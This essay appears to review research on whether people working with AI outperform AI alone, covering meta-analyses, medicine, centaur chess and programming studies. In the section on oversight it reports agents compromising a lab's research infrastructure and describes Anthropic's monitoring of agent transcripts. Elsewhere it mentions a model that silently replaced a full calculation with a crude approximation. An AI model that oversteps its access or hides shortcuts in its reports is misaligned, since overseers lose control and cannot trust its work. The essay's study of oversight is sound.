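The partnership looks more promising for choosing the research question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. An obvious weakness of this test is that an original proposal nobody else thought of would score badly. Both studies nevertheless suggest that a person who knows which questions matter can still contribute, and OpenAI's researchers already divide the work roughly this way.

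### Whether people notice mistakes

On safety, Weston and Foerster argue that people who take part at every step can steer the research toward human needs. This works only if those people understand the AI's work well enough to spot problems and have the power to fix them.

Researchers find AI-written work hard to judge. In August 2026 Anthropic released TASTE, a benchmark in which experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by Claude. At first, they agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed their scores and Anthropic dropped the ones they were unsure of. These results suggest that one researcher's quick approval of an AI's plan is a poor safeguard and that discussion improves it, although some disagreements may arise because two proposals are equally good.

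Reviewers also miss errors that they could easily check. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 100 invented references across 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers are a small share of the thousands the conference accepts. But searching for the title is enough to expose an invented reference, whereas a subtle flaw in an experiment may take days to find.

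Emami and colleagues, most of whom work at US national laboratories, want researchers to study the scientist and the agent as a pair. They reviewed "AI scientist" systems and found that most let people set the goal and judge the finished work, or comment at fixed points. Few let a scientist interrupt at any time.

They also gave an agent running on GPT-5 mini ten research tasks and a way to ask its user for help. Even when encouraged to ask, it asked only one question across all ten tasks, and it tended to make assumptions when something it needed was missing. When the researchers required it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The lower score is little evidence about the value of human advice, because every question received an automatic reply telling the agent to continue. The experiment does support Weston and Foerster's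 view that collaboration needs its own training, at least for a small model.

In the paper's case studies, experts working with an AI caught serious mistakes. A computer scientist writing up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro corrected a false assumption in one step of the proof. A physicist modeling nuclear fusion with GPT-5 noticed that the model had replaced a full calculation with a crude approximation without mentioning it. These are published successes by people who knew their subjects very well, so they show that joint work can catch errors but not how often it does.

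Emami and colleagues express the trade-off as a simple difference:

$$U = CA - CD$$

Here $U$ is the overall value of the team, $CA$ is how much better the team does than its best member would alone, and $CD$ is the cost of communicating and coordinating. They expect the cost to outweigh the advantage where software can check the results automatically. This is a difficulty for co-improvement, because much AI research has a measurable score. By their reasoning, people should contribute most to the parts that lack such a score, such as deciding what a model ought to value.

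### Whether people can change course

People cannot look at everything that thousands of agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and send about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The software that ranks the transcripts determines whether those 50 include the ones that matter. Another system blocks dangerous actions, and in August it stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Such monitoring may work well, but it involves people far less than the research Weston and Foerster describe, in which people take part at each step.

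People can still stop the work. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company could act on a known problem even when this interrupted its own training. But the agents had already done the damage, and a company with fully automated research could have taken the same steps. Any added benefit of co-improvement would have to come from noticing trouble earlier.

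Laboratories could test for that by planting flaws in research projects, such as training a model on its own test questions without disclosing it. Some researchers would work on projects with the AI, others would see only the finished reports, and an AI auditor would check a third set of projects alone. If the researchers who worked with the AI caught no more flaws than the auditor did, Weston and Foerster's main reason for expecting safety would be wrong.

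The proposal would fail if autonomous research matched joint research in quality and safety at lower cost, including on problems with no ready-made score. It seems at least as likely that AI alone would be faster and joint research safer. Weston and Foerster could then no longer tell companies that co-improvement serves their own interests as well as everyone else's. A company that chose it would give up speed for safety, and its competitors would have a reason not to follow unless governments required them to.

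## Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

Weston and Foerster's claim that people and AI together outperform AI alone is untested in AI research, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people use AI to answer exam questions, diagnose patients or write code. Most compare people who have AI with people who don't. Few also measure how well the AI does alone, which anyone choosing between a partner and an autonomous system needs to know.

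### One hundred patients

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task. Complementarity is the case in which the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, gives the usual definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$C = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) - L_T$$

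Here $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_T$ are the average losses of the person, the AI and the team. The simplest loss is the share of cases each gets wrong. The team achieves complementarity if $C$ is greater than zero.

Suppose a doctor and a program each decide whether 100 patients have skin cancer. The doctor is wrong about 20 patients, the program is wrong about 10, and both are wrong about 4. To do better than the program alone, the two together have to make fewer than 10 mistakes. The doctor is right about 6 of the 10 patients the program gets wrong, so someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the program would get 96 right.

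A real doctor has to judge when to trust the program. The two disagree about 22 patients, and the program is right about 16 of them and the doctor about the other 6. If the doctor corrects $r$ of the program's mistakes and wrongly overrules it $w$ times, the team gets $90 + r - w$ patients right. A doctor who corrects five of the six mistakes but wrongly overrules the program six times ends up with 89. That is 9 more than the doctor would get alone but 1 fewer than the program would, so researchers who never tested the program alone would conclude that the partnership had succeeded.

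The possible gain shrinks as the machine improves, as it does with human review of an AI agent's actions. In this table the doctor still makes 20 mistakes per 100 patients, and is still right on 60 per cent of the patients the program gets wrong.

| Program's mistakes | Mistakes the doctor could correct | Patients only the program gets right | Disagreements the doctor must judge correctly to match the program |
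|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 73 per cent |
| 5 | 3 | 18 | 86 per cent |
| 1 | 0.6 | 19.6 | 97 per cent |

The 60 per cent is generous, because the cases that a very good program still gets wrong are probably hard for people too. But if it held, always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the program's would remove 60 per cent of the program's mistakes in every row, which could matter a lot where a mistake can kill someone.

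Ferrario also compares the team with a stricter standard, which is always choosing the better of the partners' two answers. That would score 96 in this example, and a team that only picks between the two answers can never beat it. Ferrario proves that averaging the partners' probabilities can't beat it either on yes-or-no questions, under common scoring methods. To get 97, the team would have to reach an answer that neither partner started with, as people sometimes do when they talk a problem through.

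The doctor's six extra correct answers could come from information that the AI lacks or fails to use. The doctor may know something about the patient, for example, that the electronic record leaves out. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for cases where either partner has information that the other is missing or not using. It measures how much an ideal decision-maker who already had the AI's answer would gain from also seeing the person's answer. If that gain is close to zero, the person's judgment contains almost nothing that the AI has missed, and a better screen layout won't change that.

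### Hundreds of experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams from 2020 to 2023. On average the teams did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes how the results varied. Teams did worse than the better partner when making decisions, and better when creating content. They did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

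Most of those experiments used older AI that could not hold a conversation. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeat their review for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculating. They cover 420 papers and plan to add new ones. They report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
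|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the better partner averages 70, a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations means the team averages 66.5. The margin of error runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the shortfall may not have grown since 2024, but there is no sign that better AI has removed it.

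There is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so one can infer little from their results about the agents of late 2026. Their estimate of the gain over people alone may also be too high, since gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments.

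Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the example of the two diagnosticians, because a person who does a separate part has fewer chances to overrule a correct answer. But the researchers looked at many such features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* summarizes a study by Chen and Chan (2024), which found that the division matters in creative work too. Non-experts produced work closer to an expert's when a language model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, because they stayed too close to it.

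The usual design of these experiments may also hold teams back. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had neglected ways to help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. A doctor who never hears how her patients fared can't discover that the program tends to fail on scarred skin. Studies that gave feedback had somewhat better team results, though the paper calls this finding tentative.

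If the shortfall disappears in later updates, that alone won't show that partnership works, because people who accepted every answer from a stronger AI would match it exactly. The results would show that people were adding something only if people with AI outperformed AI alone on tasks where the AI is the stronger partner.

### Advice and conversation

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), one of the largest recent studies, found that people working with either of two language models did better than that model alone. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of the models. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39 per cent. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's abilities, the researchers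 estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16.

Llama was wrong more often than the people it helped, so they can't have gained simply by copying it. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, teams did 4.6 points better than if they had always followed the more accurate partner. Some people apparently used the conversation to work out answers that neither they nor Llama had at the start.

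Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. Those people got only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they would have got by always choosing the better of the two answers. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

Conversation may explain the difference, since a person who doubts an answer can ask how the AI got it. But the two experiments also used different questions and different kinds of AI. The newer meta-analysis covers only generative AI, much of it presumably conversational, and still finds a shortfall. Part of the gain may also come from giving the model several turns instead of one, and a program could supply the follow-up questions in place of a person.

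Solving problems well alone only moderately predicted working well with AI. Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate how much each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People who scored higher got better answers from the AI and did better with it, but had no clear advantage when working alone. The study can't show that this skill caused the better results. If the skill did cause them and people can learn it, many of the experiments in the meta-analyses tested people who were still beginners at it.

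### Medicine

In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The 50 doctors worked through written descriptions of patients. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

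Written cases put the doctor at a disadvantage, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. In a clinic, the doctor can also feel a patient's abdomen or notice that the patient is playing down his pain. Guo and colleagues look for this kind of extra information, which written cases leave out.

For other medical work, people with AI can't yet be compared with AI alone. Colonoscopy software, for example, can't steer the instrument, so it can't be scored on its own. For judging the quality of medical research, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone.

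### Centaur chess

Chess is the most famous example of people improving on a machine that was already better than they were. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts that Garry Kasparov introduced "centaur chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help, years after Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Between 2005 and 2008, organizers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, programs and teams. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that teams consistently finished first, although the programs could already beat any human player. The winners said it helped to know where their program was weak.

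Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to find out how much depends on that knowledge. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The teams played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

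| Player | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a much stronger chess program | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by a program that could simulate all the players | 0.80 |

The strong chess program would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves. It did worse as a manager because it chose moves that it could have followed up well, but Maia or Leela had to play the next ones. The trained network had much less chess knowledge but had learned when each partner tended to be right.

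As the researchers replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions, the team's advantage shrank and then disappeared under both realistic managers. The manager that could simulate everyone still gained considerably, but only by looking ahead at the opponent's replies, which no real player can do. The weaker partner still has a few good moves to offer, but hardly anyone can tell which they are. The same thing happens to the doctor in the lower rows of the table. The simulation leaves out conversation and human learning, so real centaurs might keep an advantage for longer.

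### What programmers produce with AI

The largest studies of AI in everyday work are about programmers. They measure what people gain from using AI, but can't show what AI would have produced alone.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and published releases by 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

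Their explanation is that AI speeds up the writing of code while people still have to review it, combine it and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production in which both count equally, this gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

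where $A$ is the amount of code that AI supplies, $H$ is the human effort that goes into the next step, and $Y$ is the finished output. All three start at 1. If $A$ doubles and $H$ stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it by more than 26 per cent.

Economists would call people and AI complements here, because extra code makes an hour of human effort more valuable. Complementarity can also mean that a team does better than either member alone, which is a different claim. A reviewer can be a bottleneck because her judgment is irreplaceable, which would be a reason to keep her. But if she is a bottleneck only because company rules require her signature, that would be a reason to let AI do the reviewing.

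He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that has partly done this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. Among the 802 developers studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI increased output by about 46%, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller increases that could be due to chance.

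The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which human reviewers left a comment also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent.

Developers undid changes no more often than before, so human review may have been catching few serious mistakes. But counting undone changes misses slower damage, such as code that works today but that nobody understands when it breaks next year. The company could learn more by randomly assigning changes to human or AI review and comparing how much trouble they caused a year later.

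### Testing people and AI together

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o led Llama by 32 points when the models worked alone, and by about 6 when people worked with them. A developer who looked only at the first figure would greatly overestimate how much better GPT-4o is as a partner. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the test problems together. Brynjolfsson had earlier warned of the Turing Trap, and the proposal is partly meant to keep human labor valuable. They suggest permanent leaderboards and randomized trials to find out what makes a team better. A trial might give some participants a stronger model and others an hour of training, and see which helps more.

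Jan Kulveit and three co-authors develop the idea in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They propose three groups of measures:

| Group | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Team performance | Quality, speed, cost, reliability and originality of the work |
| Effects on the person | Learning, mental effort, sense of control, and whether trust matches the AI's reliability |
| Quality of the collaboration | Time spent communicating, shared understanding, and recovery from mistakes |

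The second group is essential because the test is meant to discourage replacing people. If researchers scored only the team's performance, a developer could win by building an AI that did everything while the person watched. For example, an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time with a passive user would beat a person and AI who worked together and were right 97 per cent of the time.

The obvious objection to testing people and AI together is that it takes too much of people's time. If teams using one model solve 50 per cent of problems and teams using another solve 53 per cent, researchers would need about 4,400 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per attempt, that is 2,200 hours of people's time for each model, whereas testing the AI alone requires no human participants. Having the same people use both models would reduce the time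 needed, but it would still be a lot for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that developers don't need to test every version with people. They propose three tiers of testing. Every model would take cheap tests without a human partner, programs that imitate users would then help developers choose between designs, and only models close to release would work with real participants. Researchers could also share testing platforms, as drug companies share firms that recruit patients for trials. The middle tier is the least certain, because Kulveit and his co-authors admit that simulated users probably show too little tiredness, emotion and bias. An AI that learned to work well with simulated programmers might therefore exhaust real ones.

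A proposed first benchmark would use real software problems from GitHub to compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together in real time, and a person and an AI handing tasks back and forth. Researchers would count the problems solved, record when people rightly or wrongly overruled the AI, and test people's unaided skill before and after. The AI-alone condition would fill the largest gap in the studies of programmers, which don't include one. Researchers would first have to measure participants' experience with AI, since it could distort the results.

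*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three of these conditions. It recruited 45 programming students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant, with an hour for each task. The tasks included vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, along with work that is tedious and slow for a person. People alone succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts (19 per cent), and people with AI succeeded in 28 (31 per cent). The best AI alone passed 0.67 per cent. About half the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

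People with AI had a large lead over AI alone because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that AI systems almost always failed, so AI alone was certain to score low. They used models from mid-2025 and acknowledge that later ones may solve some of the tasks unaided. The result shows that in 2025 there were problems on which people and AI together achieved much more than AI did alone, but it doesn't show how common such problems were. Luo and colleagues could track how long the human contribution lasts by rerunning the same tasks with each new generation of models.

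A sample of ordinary jobs would be more informative. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 322 jobs that clients paid for on the freelance site Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the work against them, and the same method can grade work by an AI alone or by a person with AI. But the jobs are simple and clearly described, so a human partner has less to add than when the client is unsure what to ask for.

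### When the team adds no accuracy

In a growing number of tasks, a person working with a strong AI will not make it more accurate. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity, where a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone, is a poor test of whether the person should stay. A doctor and a program that are each wrong half the time achieve it if they are wrong 45 per cent of the time together. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a patient can't use it to decide whether to believe today's diagnosis. An average improvement can also hide worse results for one group of patients.

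It also ignores the resources a team uses. Suppose a team gets 96.5 per cent of diagnoses right and the AI alone gets 96, but the team takes ten minutes of a doctor's time per patient. The team gets one more diagnosis right for every 200 patients, which takes the doctor about 33 hours. Ferrario and his two co-authors want researchers to report the resources used, and to treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable.

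Accountability is the most common reason for keeping a person involved. Patients and courts want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But a person who signs off on a decision without reviewing it provides little accountability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. For the developers whose work looked most automated, the rate was below 30 per cent, though it was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024.

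As with AI agents, people can stay accountable without approving every decision. A hospital could be liable for its diagnostic program's errors, and a senior doctor could check a random sample of cases. This arrangement would leave little of the partnership that Licklider and Engelbart wanted.

The argument from values is stronger because, as in the housing dispute, a good forecast doesn't settle what to do. A program might correctly estimate that an operation gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of five more years and a 10 per cent chance of dying in surgery, but whether to operate depends on how she feels about those odds. This is a much stronger reason to involve the patient than to involve the radiologist.

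A better argument for keeping experts involved is that someone needs the skill to notice when a program starts to fail, perhaps after a hospital buys a new scanner. But if a team diagnoses 94 patients in 100 correctly and the program alone would get 96, two more patients in every 100 are misdiagnosed to keep doctors in practice. A hospital could avoid most of those extra errors by having doctors practice on old cases, or by having them commit to an answer before seeing the program's and then follow the program unless they can point to something it missed. The second arrangement would also record who was right when they disagreed, which doctors need to know to learn when to overrule the program.
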